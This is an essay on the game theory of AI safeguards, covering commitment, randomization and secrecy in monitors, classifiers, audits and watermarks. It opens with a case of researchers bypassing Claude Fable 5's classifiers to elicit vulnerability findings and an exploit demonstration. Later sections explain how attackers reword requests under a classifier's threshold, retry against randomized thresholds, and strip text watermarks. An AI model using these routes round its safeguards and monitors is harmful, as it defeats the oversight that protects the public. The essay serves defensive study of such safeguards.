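# First-Mover Disadvantage in AI Safeguards: What Happens When Defenders Commit Before Attackers Adapt

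## Choosing a safeguard before the attacker acts

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or a piece of content. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot and an invisible mark that identifies machine-written text. The defender, who builds the safeguard, usually has to choose a design before the attackers, who want to get past it, choose a method. Attackers who can study the design will pick a method to suit it. Game theorists, security agencies and AI developers have all studied how much this order of moves hurts the defender and what might make up for the disadvantage, using rather different kinds of evidence.

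Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in this position when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted system that Anthropic rated above any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. To keep the public from using those skills, Anthropic relied largely on classifiers, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the blocking threshold would still find nothing of much use.

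By 12 June the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around the classifiers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls that day. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. On 30 June it announced a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

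The bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that many could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also had the unusual advantage of making the repair while the model was offline, so nobody could use the bypass in the meantime. The 99% figure applies to a technique the company already knew about when it trained the new classifier, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will handle new techniques. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

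### Who can still change a safeguard

Anthropic could repair its classifier because the model runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. Every request passes through the current version of the classifier. The developer decides at launch what the classifier should catch and how strict it should be, but it can replace that version at any time. Anthropic has published long lists of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, with a warning that the classifiers "might change over time".

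A developer has that control only over the copies of a model it hosts. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs, anyone can download the model and run it without a classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from such a release as irreversible and the model's safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

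Monitors review activity and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where a developer can put one: the computing hardware, the incoming requests, the model's internal activity, the reasoning steps that some models write out before answering, and the finished output. Monitors overlap with classifiers, since a classifier that flags a request for review instead of blocking it is working as a monitor. But monitors differ in timing because they can also review activity after it has happened. For example, Anthropic's other protections for Fable 5 include checking past use for patterns of misuse.

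The operator of a monitor decides in advance what to watch and how much reviewing effort to spend on each part of the traffic. It can change that allocation within a day without changing the model, and if it has kept records, it can apply a new rule to past activity. But it cannot recall an answer the model has already given, and it cannot watch everything. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole proposal on the fact that human reviewers, and the weaker models that assist them, have limited capacity, so someone has to choose what they check.

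Defenders lose control of protections added to content much sooner, because the content leaves their systems. One example is the text watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for new Claude models, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several next words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who holds the key can check whether a long run of word choices fits it.

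Some safeguards are irrevocable protections: once the defender has released something with the safeguard attached, it can no longer change that safeguard on copies that others hold. The watermark in text written by Claude is one example. Anthropic can adopt a new key or a better method, but the change will affect only later text, and people who hold old copies can work on them for as long as they like. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but acknowledges that a rewrite replacing every word removes it. Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about such watermarks in general, and cite studies in which researchers removed, forged or degraded them with fairly simple processing. The developers of Glaze, a tool that subtly alters artworks to hinder AI imitation of an artist's style, likewise warn that a future algorithm could expose works already protected.

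### Leaders, followers and two channels

In game theory, the leader is the player who commits first, and the follower is the player who sees something of that commitment and then responds. A commitment is a choice that the leader cannot change before the follower acts. In a security game, the leader is a defender who spreads limited resources over several targets, and the follower is an attacker who then picks one. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues developed such games for airport police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard. These defenders must protect the same places day after day with too few people, while an attacker can watch for weeks before acting.

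A small security game shows the main ideas. Suppose a company's model can be misused through two channels, A and B, and the company has one monitor that can watch only one channel at a time. If an attacker uses an unwatched channel, the company loses 10 if it is A and 4 if it is B. If the channel is watched, the company loses nothing. The attacker wants to maximize the company's loss.

| Company's loss | Attack on A | Attack on B |
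|---|---|---|
| Monitor on A | 0 | 4 |
| Monitor on B | 10 | 0 |

Each player has two pure strategies, or definite actions. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over those actions, such as tossing a coin each morning to decide which channel to watch. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the company openly fixes its monitor on A, the attacker's best response is to use B, and the company loses 4. If it openly fixes the monitor on B, the attacker uses A and the company loses 10. So a company that must openly and permanently commit to one channel should pick A. If it knew which channel the attacker would use, it would monitor that channel and lose nothing.

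Two solution concepts apply to games like this. The usual one when players move at the same time is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The two-channel game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the company monitors channel A, the attacker prefers B. The company would then rather monitor B, the attacker would then prefer A, and the cycle repeats. Any Nash equilibrium must therefore involve randomizing between the channels.

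A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. For a company restricted to pure strategies, that means monitor on A, attack on B, loss of 4. The company will regret the position of its monitor as soon as the attack arrives, and would move it if it could. Only the commitment holds it there. (A well-chosen mixed strategy does better than 4, even when the attacker knows the probabilities.)

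If the attacker finds two targets equally attractive, the definition needs a rule for which one it picks. Tambe and colleagues report that all the deployed systems they describe assume the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, which is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. There is a decent argument for this assumption, although it sounds optimistic, and their illustrative game shows how it works. The game has two targets, and the attacker gains 1 by hitting either one when it is unguarded and loses 1 by hitting either one when it is guarded. The defender gains 10 by stopping an attack on the first target and loses 10 by missing an attack on the second. The other outcomes are worth nothing to the defender.

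Suppose a single guard splits its time evenly between two targets. The attacker is then indifferent between them, and the defender can expect either plus 5 or minus 5, depending on which one the attacker picks. But if the guard spends 51% of its time on the second target, the attacker strictly prefers the first, and the defender can expect 4.9. That is almost the full 5, and it doesn't rely on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour. In the two-channel game, how the attacker breaks ties doesn't affect the company's loss, because the attacker values exactly what the company loses, so any attacks it is indifferent between cause the same loss.

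### What "moving first" runs together

The company's loss of 4 depends on three conditions: the company chose before the attacker did, the attacker saw the choice, and the company could not move the monitor afterwards. Models often assume all three. In the Stackelberg version of *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), for example, the defender places its protection on a network, the attacker observes the placement with certainty, and the attacker then works out the best route around it. Real safeguards meet some of these conditions and not others.

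The leader is the side that commits to a policy first, even if the other side acts first. Kim and colleagues consider people who are paid to rate a model's answers and who submit corrupted ratings to skew its training. These attackers act before any auditor looks at their work. The auditor is still the leader, because it set its policy on what to check before the corrupted ratings came in, and an attacker who has noticed which samples the auditor checks can plan around that policy.

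Moving first also does no harm by itself if nobody can see the move. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) makes this point with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or one hardened against tampered images. The attacker prepares tampered images on a stand-in model, also either ordinary or hardened, and usually does best when the stand-in matches the defender's choice. An attacker who cannot examine the defender's model is in the same position as one who chooses at the same time as the defender, so Fenaux and colleagues solve that case as a simultaneous game. They then solve the game again with the defender's choice announced.

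For one attack on a standard image collection, the attacker causes errors on 36.07% of images when the defender's choice is hidden and 36.41% when it is public. Across 18 combinations of attack and image collection, announcing the choice hurt the defender in 11, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. These losses are small, though the attacker learns only whether the model is hardened. Fenaux and colleagues also require the defender who announces to pick one option, while the defender who hides the choice may randomize between options. The figures therefore measure only the loss from publicly committing to one definite choice, which is narrower than the loss from openness in general.

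Attackers can usually see some of a safeguard but not all of it. Anthropic keeps its watermark key secret but has described the method publicly. It has also said which kinds of request Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, though not the exact boundary. Because users are notified whenever a request is blocked, a patient attacker can learn more about that boundary by trial and error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will rarely know a defender's full policy. They assume full knowledge anyway as a precaution, because a policy that holds up when much of it has leaked should also hold up when less has.

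The last factor is whether the defender can choose again. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a jailbreak attempt as a conversation in rounds. In each round, the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. The defender always moves first but can choose differently in the next round. Anthropic needed 18 days to get from the export order to a new classifier for Fable 5. A defender gets no second choice of watermark for an essay already saved on someone's laptop.

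The length of the commitment matters only relative to the attacker's speed. If the company in the two-channel game can move its monitor every hour and an attack takes a week to prepare, the attacker gains little from knowing where the monitor was when preparation began. If an attack takes a minute, the attacker has plenty of time to use what it sees before the monitor moves again.

Researchers and developers have proposed three remedies for the disadvantage of moving first. Randomization means committing to probabilities instead of a single action, as Kim and colleagues recommend for audits of training data. Secrecy means hiding some or all of the choice from attackers, which is why the Glaze team gives its program away free but does not publish the code. Rapid updating means finding and closing holes faster than attackers can exploit them. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model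 of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) treat this effort as an investment the defender makes while anticipating how hard the attacker will search.

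## What game theory says about committing first

In the two-channel game, a company that openly fixes its monitor on channel A loses 4, because the attacker uses B. The company can do better by choosing the monitor's position at random each day. Suppose it watches A with probability p and B the rest of the time. An attack on A gets through with probability 1 − p and then causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 10(1 − p). An attack on B gets through with probability p and then causes a loss of 4, so the expected loss is 4p. The attacker picks whichever channel has the larger expected loss. Raising p lowers the expected loss on A and raises it on B, so the company does best where the two are equal. Solving 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 5/7. The expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever channel the attacker uses.

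The attacker gains nothing from knowing the 5/7 figure, but the company must keep each day's draw secret. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing at random among commitments that the follower can see. If the attacker can check each morning where the monitor is, it will always use the other channel. The company then loses 4 on five days out of seven and 10 on the other two, an average of 5.71, which is worse than never moving the monitor. An attacker that sees the draw imperfectly will cause an average loss between 2.86 and 5.71.

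Suppose the two sides move at the same time. In the Nash equilibrium, the company again watches A with probability 5/7, the attacker uses A with probability 2/7, and the expected loss is again 2.86. The losses match because the game is zero-sum, so one player's loss is the other's gain. Conitzer uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to show that in such games a player does equally well by committing to the best mixed strategy or by moving simultaneously. The extra 1.14 that the company loses with a fixed monitor therefore comes entirely from committing to one definite action, and the company would lose nothing extra by going first with a hidden random draw.

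### Why a leader can gain

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, going first can be an advantage. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in two-player games with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This result relies on the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

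Conitzer gives the intuition for the proof. Suppose the leader publicly commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower was using in that equilibrium is still a best response, because the follower would have dropped any action that was worse for it than another. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, it will pick an action at least as good for the leader as the average over the actions it was mixing. So the leader can get at least its equilibrium payoff by committing, and a different commitment may give it more.

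If we drop the assumption about ties, the leader can often break a tie itself by shifting its probabilities slightly, as the guard did earlier. In some games no such shift exists, and the leader's payoff could fall anywhere in an interval. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that this interval is at least as good for the leader as the range of its Nash payoffs.

The theorem has several conditions that matter for safeguards. The leader must be unable to back out and must know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict its response. The follower must see the leader's probabilities and respond in its own best interest. The leader must also be free to randomize, because the guarantee doesn't hold for a leader restricted to definite actions. Announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors is a bad idea, as Conitzer notes, but announcing that you will play each option a third of the time does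 no harm.

In a small game from Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 work on computing commitments, the leader strictly gains by committing first. (Conitzer's later article uses the same game but lowers each of the leader's payoffs by 1, which doesn't affect the reasoning.) Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
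|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays Top, because Top gives it 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower anticipates this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to Bottom, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even mix of Top and Bottom makes the follower indifferent between Left and Right, and if it then plays Right, the leader gets 3.5, the average of 4 and 3. A leader that doesn't want to rely on how the follower breaks the tie can commit to playing Bottom 51% of the time and get 3.49.

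The leader gains from committing only if it can't change its mind. If it just announced that it would play Bottom, it would want to switch to Top and collect 4 once the follower had chosen Right. The follower would anticipate the switch and play Left.

Inspections are closer to how a company audits its users. Suppose the company loses 1 by auditing a user, 10 if it doesn't audit a user who misuses the model, and 4 in total, including the audit, if it does. A user gains 1 from misuse that goes unaudited, loses 4 if caught, for example by losing an account they depend on, and gets 0 by behaving. If the company audits 20% of the time, a user's expected gain from misuse is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the user is indifferent between misusing the model and behaving.

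In the simultaneous game, the company audits 20% of the time and the user misuses the model with probability 1/7. The company's expected loss is 10/7 (about 1.43). If the company can commit to auditing 20% of the time and the user behaves when indifferent, the expected loss falls to 0.2, all of it from audits. Committing to audit 21% of the time makes behaving strictly better for the user, and the company's expected loss is then 0.21. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows more generally that in two-by-two games of this kind, the leader commits to exactly its Nash probability and still earns more than in the simultaneous game, while the follower's payoff stays the same.

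The company gains from committing because it can't drop the audits later. If all users behaved and the company were free to choose again, it would save money by dropping them, and misuse would then become worthwhile. The simultaneous game therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone behaves. A company that has committed to auditing avoids this problem, but only if it keeps auditing after months of finding nothing.

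Deterrence also depends on the attacker having something to lose. Someone who sends jailbreak attempts from throwaway accounts may lose almost nothing when the company catches one. If the attacker loses nothing by being caught, misuse is worth trying at any audit rate below 100%, and the company can't get the benefit of commitment just described.

### Compared with what?

The usual complaint about AI safeguards is that the defender does worse by going first than by going second. This complaint and the theorem can both be right, as the two-channel game shows, because the theorem compares going first with moving at the same time.

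| When the company places its monitor | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| After seeing which channel the attacker uses | 0 |
| At the same time as the attacker | 2.86 |
| Before the attacker, by a hidden random draw | 2.86 |
| Before the attacker, on one fixed channel | 4 |

Seeing the attack first would be worth 2.86 to the company, but it can't achieve that gain by randomizing, whatever probabilities it chooses. Randomizing recovers only 1.14, the difference between the fixed monitor and the hidden random draw.

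Economists noticed the same pattern in markets where companies compete on price. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) analyses two companies selling partial substitutes, and cites a 1985 paper by Esther Gal-Or among the earlier work on why the second mover gains. To apply its formulas, suppose two identical companies have no costs, and each company's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus 0.9 times its rival's price.

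| Timing | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leader | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Follower | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The leader sets a high price because it knows the follower will respond by raising its own price above 0.91, which sends some customers back to the leader. The leader therefore does better than it would if both moved at once. The follower does better still, because it benefits from the leader's high price and can also undercut it, so each company would rather follow than lead.

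Van Damme and Hurkens note that when companies choose quantities instead of prices, the leader typically does best and the follower worst, with simultaneous moves in between. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) found that in a broad class of games between two identical players, the follower does either better than the leader or worse than it would have done with simultaneous moves.

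This result doesn't carry over directly, because a defender and an attacker are not identical players. But price leadership works because the follower's best response helps the leader, and that is a useful property to look for in a safeguard. A jailbreaker's best response to a fixed filter is to find a way round it, which doesn't help the defender. A defender who goes first needs to make the attacker's best response less harmful, such as by deterring the attack or steering it towards a less important target.

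A leader can also give away information by moving. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, models companies choosing how much to produce when the leader has private information about demand. The leader cuts its output to make demand look low, but the follower can still almost always infer the truth from that output, and over a wide range of conditions the follower ends up better off. Similarly, an attacker might learn from a safeguard's detailed list of blocked requests which knowledge the developer considers most dangerous. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers games in which both players know all the payoffs from the start.

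### Security games and how to solve them

The two-channel game is a small security game. In the standard formal version, which Kim and colleagues use, each target t has four payoffs. If the attacker hits t while a resource covers it, the defender gets Dc(t) and the attacker gets Ac(t). If t is uncovered when hit, the defender gets Du(t) and the attacker gets Au(t). Coverage never hurts the defender or helps the attacker, so Dc(t) ≥ Du(t) and Au(t) ≥ Ac(t).

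These payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target is covered at the time. If an attack on one terminal succeeds, the payoffs are the same whichever other terminal the guards were watching. This greatly simplifies the problem, as Jain, An and Tambe point out in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*. The defender's mixed strategy reduces to one coverage probability c(t) for each target. Ten guards can cover ten out of a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but if each guard can cover any target, the calculation needs only a hundred probabilities.

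If the attacker hits t, the defender's expected payoff is c(t)Dc(t) + (1 − c(t))Du(t). The attacker's expected payoff is c(t)Ac(t) + (1 − c(t))Au(t). The difficulty is that the attacker's choice of target depends on the coverage, which is what the defender is trying to choose. The usual solution is to take each target in turn, suppose that the attacker will choose it, and find the best coverage that makes this true. For a target t* and m interchangeable resources, the defender solves the following problem:

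- Choose the coverage probabilities to maximize c(t*)Dc(t*) + (1 − c(t*))Du(t*).
- The attacker's expected payoff at t* must be at least as high as at every other target.
- Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, and together they must add up to no more than m.

This is a linear program, because the quantity to maximize and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, and computers solve linear programs quickly. For some targets the program has no solution, because no allowed coverage could make the attacker prefer them. The defender compares the solutions for the other targets and uses the coverage with the highest payoff. Conitzer describes the same procedure for any two-player game written as a table, with one linear program for each of the follower's actions. He contrasts it with finding a Nash equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum, for which no known algorithm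 stays fast as games grow.

Suppose the attacker in the two-channel game gains 5 from an unwatched attack on either channel, perhaps because it sells access to the model and its customers don't care which channel it uses. The company still loses 10 from an unwatched attack on A and 4 from one on B. The attacker will now choose whichever channel the company watches less. To draw the attack to A, the company can watch A at most half the time, so it loses at least 5 on average. To draw the attack to B, it can watch B at most half the time, so it loses at least 2 on average. The company should therefore accept an attack on B and split its time evenly, or watch A very slightly more so that the result doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks a tie.

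That beats the expected loss of 2.86 in the simultaneous version of this game, where the company also splits its time evenly, but the attacker uses A with probability 2/7 and the company can't steer it towards B. Conitzer reports a more general result, which Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011. In security games where a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of the group, every best commitment for the defender is also one of its Nash equilibrium strategies. A defender who isn't sure whether attackers are watching can therefore use the same schedule either way.

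Randomizing based on a wrong guess about what attackers want can be worse than not randomizing. Suppose the company watches A 51% of the time because it expects an attacker who doesn't care which channel it uses, but the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The attacker will use A, and the company can expect to lose 4.9. It would have lost only 4 by leaving the monitor on A permanently.

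Jain and colleagues describe an extension for this problem, the Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender lists several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, and estimates how likely each type is. In the example, the company should return to watching A with probability 5/7 once more than two in seven attackers are trying to maximize its loss. The Los Angeles airport police have used a scheduler based on Bayesian games since 2007. The defender still has to supply the types and their probabilities, and can get those wrong too.

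### Classifiers that attackers can read

An attacker facing a classifier usually isn't limited to a list of targets, because it can rewrite a request until the classifier lets it through. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer studied this kind of problem in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), with email spam as their main example. The email provider chooses a filter, and the spammer changes its messages in response. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters gave a similar problem its usual name. The designer announces a classifier, and the person it will judge can then change their features at a cost. The designer wants the classifier to give the right answer for the person's original features.

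Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and those that score 70 or more as originally worded are dangerous. Attackers can reword a request to lower its score by up to 10 points, but further changes would make the answer useless to them. A classifier that blocks everything from 70 up will miss reworded requests that started between 70 and 79. A designer who anticipates the rewording will block everything from 60 up. This stops all the dangerous requests but also blocks honest users whose requests score between 60 and 69.

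In this example, the defender gets more false alarms because it commits first. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A margin like this protects only against as much rewording as the designer planned for. If someone finds a trick that lowers scores by 40 points, the same classifier will let through nearly everything it was meant to stop.

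A classifier with a fixed threshold is also a pure strategy, so von Stengel and Zamir's theorem offers its designer no guarantee. The designer could randomize the threshold, but this may not help much if attackers can retry without penalty. If the system draws a new threshold for each submission, and a dangerous request gets through on half of all draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. A guard who catches an intruder usually prevents a second attempt, but someone whose prompt is blocked may be able to try again within seconds unless the developer limits retries or closes accounts.

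*Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018) analyzes a more detailed case, in which the manager of a social network chooses the settings of a detector at each account. Content that a detector flags stops spreading. The attacker, who knows all the settings, picks an account from which to launch a malicious post, then alters the post, within a fixed limit, to reach as many people as possible without any detector flagging it. Because the detectors differ, an altered post that passes one may not pass another. If no permitted alteration would get past the detectors, the attacker sends the original. The manager wants harmless posts to spread and malicious ones to stop, and a weight sets the relative importance of the two goals.

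This problem is much harder to solve than a standard security game. To judge any group of settings, the manager has to work out which post and starting point would be the attacker's best response. Yu and colleagues first simplify the problem by assuming that the manager knows where the attack will start. They then drop that assumption and use a heuristic, which finds good settings but doesn't guarantee the best ones. In their experiments, the heuristic does much better than approaches that ignore the network's structure.

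### A proposal for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games for three decisions in AI development: which training data to audit, where to look for faults before releasing a model, and which model to use for each task. Their paper contains no experiments, and they leave building testbeds to future work.

When a security game is applied to training data, the targets are the human judgments that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite research in which attackers meaningfully shifted a model's outputs by corrupting 1–5% of these judgments. Developers often filter out suspicious data with fixed rules, which encourages attackers to submit data that barely passes. An audit based on a security game would partly randomize its checks and give more attention to samples that strongly influence the model or to raters who behave oddly.

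In the plan for evaluations, the organization assigns its limited reviewers to fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more frequent in coding, for example, but much more harmful in medicine. The organization would solve the game to determine how much effort to devote to each field. Reviewers would then test the model in those fields as usual, including by trying to jailbreak it. In deployment, the more reliable or capable models have limited capacity, and the operator decides which tasks should get them.

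Kim and colleagues let the "attacker" in the evaluation and deployment games represent accidental failures as well as malicious people. This can produce the wrong answer, because accidents don't adapt to the defender's schedule. Suppose accidents cause the harm in the two-channel game and are equally likely on either channel. A company that always watches A loses an average of 2 per accident, while one that watches A with probability 5/7 loses 2.86. Planning for a clever opponent makes sense when the company fears the worst case or has no idea how likely the accidents are. If it has good data on ordinary failures, it should use that data.

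With real attackers, the main difficulty is estimating the payoffs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would have to estimate how much harm each corrupted sample would cause, using noisy data and raters who may be working together. Records of real attacks, such as jailbreak logs, are too limited to show much about what attackers want. Both models and attackers also change over time, so estimates may become outdated.

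The targets are also hard to list. An airport has a known number of terminals, but a language model can fail in an open-ended number of ways, some of which appear only when it combines several steps or works with other models. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests also miss different things, and Kim and colleagues know of no unified way to represent them as resources in a game. Deployment would require learning the payoffs while the system is running and choosing models in real time, possibly with games that have several stages.

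These difficulties seem serious enough that a developer should test any such schedule against simpler ones before relying on it.

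## Models of secrecy and of what attackers can observe

A defender who randomizes can try to hide the design of a safeguard, the probabilities it uses, or the result of the latest random draw. In the two-channel game, the design is one monitor shared between two channels, the probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7, and the result of the draw is the channel the monitor is on today.

The standard security game assumes that the attacker learns the defender's mixed strategy by surveillance before attacking, but can't see which pure strategy the defender has drawn from it (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*). That is reasonable for an airport, but it fits AI safeguards less well, because someone with an ordinary account sees only whether their own requests got through and has to guess the rest of the defender's strategy.

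Many safeguards, like Fable 5's classifiers, are partly visible to attackers. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) notes that the Stackelberg solution fits when attackers can observe the defender repeatedly, and that the Nash solution arguably fits when they can't observe the defender at all. The paper studies the cases in between, where the attacker sees only some aspects of the defender's actions.

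### When the draw leaks

Suppose the attacker in the two-channel game gets a tip each morning about which channel the monitor is watching. If the company watches A with probability 5/7, the attacker does best to trust the tip and use the other channel. The company then loses 5.71 on average, as before, if the tip is always right, and 60% of that if the tip is right 60% of the time.

A company that knows about the leak can reduce its expected loss by watching A more often, up to the point where an attacker who hears "the monitor is on B" no longer gains by switching to A. If the tip is right with probability a, that happens when the company watches A with probability 10a/(4 + 6a). The attacker then always uses B, and the expected loss is four times the probability of watching A.

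| How often the tip is right | Loss if the company watches A 5/7 of the time | Best share of time on A | Loss with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2.86 | 71% | 2.86 |
| 60% | 3.43 | 79% | 3.16 |
| 75% | 4.29 | 88% | 3.53 |
| 90% | 5.14 | 96% | 3.83 |
| 100% | 5.71 | 100% | 4.00 |

If tips are right more than 70% of the time, a company that sticks to 5/7 does worse than one that never moves its monitor. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study the general version, in which the follower knows the leader's probabilities and sees the leader's action through a noisy channel. They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium.

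### Leaders who want to be seen

A company that watches A 5/7 of the time gains nothing by hiding the probabilities. It could gain only by changing that fraction based on a guess about what attackers believe, and it would lose if the guess were wrong.

Hiding the probabilities can hurt a defender who hopes to deter attacks. The company that audits its users benefits from committing only if users know that the audit rate is high enough. The benefit therefore depends on how accurately the follower observes the leader's commitment. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

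*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game very similar to Bagwell's example. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks.

| Leader's action | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader prefers C whatever the follower does, so if both move at once they both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's action perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower's best response is S, and the leader gets 4.80.

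Now suppose the follower's signal of the leader's action is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader always played S in equilibrium, the follower would be certain of S in advance, so it would treat any signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then earn 6.40 by switching to C, so always playing S cannot be an equilibrium. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to play C, as if the follower had seen nothing.

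Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* by showing that the result depends on considering only pure strategies. The noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one. In the example, the leader plays S 99% of the time, so a signal of C is equally likely to come from a real C or from an error. This leaves the follower indifferent between S and C. It plays S after such a signal 49% of the time, just rarely enough that the leader does not prefer C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, almost the full 4.80, and with 10% noise it is still 4.60.

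Game theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play, so Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game for five rounds against changing partners. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the signal, responding with C to only 16 of the 212 S signals they received. This is decent evidence that a little noise doesn't destroy a commitment in practice, though the stakes were about 25 marks and each player had only two options.

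Bagwell's argument still identifies a real temptation, since a company could quietly cut its audits and count on users to attribute the drop to chance. The temptation also exists when observation is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader returns payoffs to those of the unobserved game, although allowing for imperfectly rational players restores the value of commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

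A more practical problem for an audit rate is that users see only a few audits. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation (2019)* studies followers who estimate a leader's mixed strategy from a limited number of observations, and includes a game in which their uncertainty always hurts the leader. It also hurts the company in the audit game. Auditing 21% of the time deterred a user who knew the rate, at an expected loss of 0.21. If instead each user watches 20 occasions and misuses the model after counting fewer than four audits, about 37% of users will do so by chance. The company's expected loss then rises to 3.36, which is worse than the 1.43 it would lose with no commitment. If it audits 40% of the time, fewer than 2% of users count fewer than four audits, and the expected loss is 0.51.

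So the advice to shift the probabilities slightly to break a tie is dangerous when attackers see or reason imprecisely. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, reach a similar conclusion for decoy machines on a network. Their attacker knows the probabilities used to place decoys but not where the decoys are, and usually picks better targets but makes some mistakes. Standard Stackelberg plans left this attacker with many targets it found equally good, and relied on it choosing the one the defender preferred. Plans that allowed for mistakes raised the defender's payoff by 46% to 175% in simulations. The gain came almost entirely from the ties, since the two kinds of plan spread their decoys nearly identically for moderately rational attackers.

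### When it stops mattering whether attackers watch

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proved the result mentioned earlier, that a defender's Stackelberg strategy is often also a Nash strategy, in which case the defender needn't know whether attackers are watching. Besides the condition on groups of targets, the result requires the attacker to hit only one target.

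The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg plan left the attacker with more than that minimum. The defender could instead start from a plan that achieves the minimum and slightly reduce coverage of the targets the attacker favoured under the Stackelberg plan. The attacker would still favour those targets, but they would have more coverage than under the Stackelberg plan, so the defender would do better. The Stackelberg plan therefore can't have been optimal. The argument works only if the defender can reduce coverage of one target without changing coverage of another.

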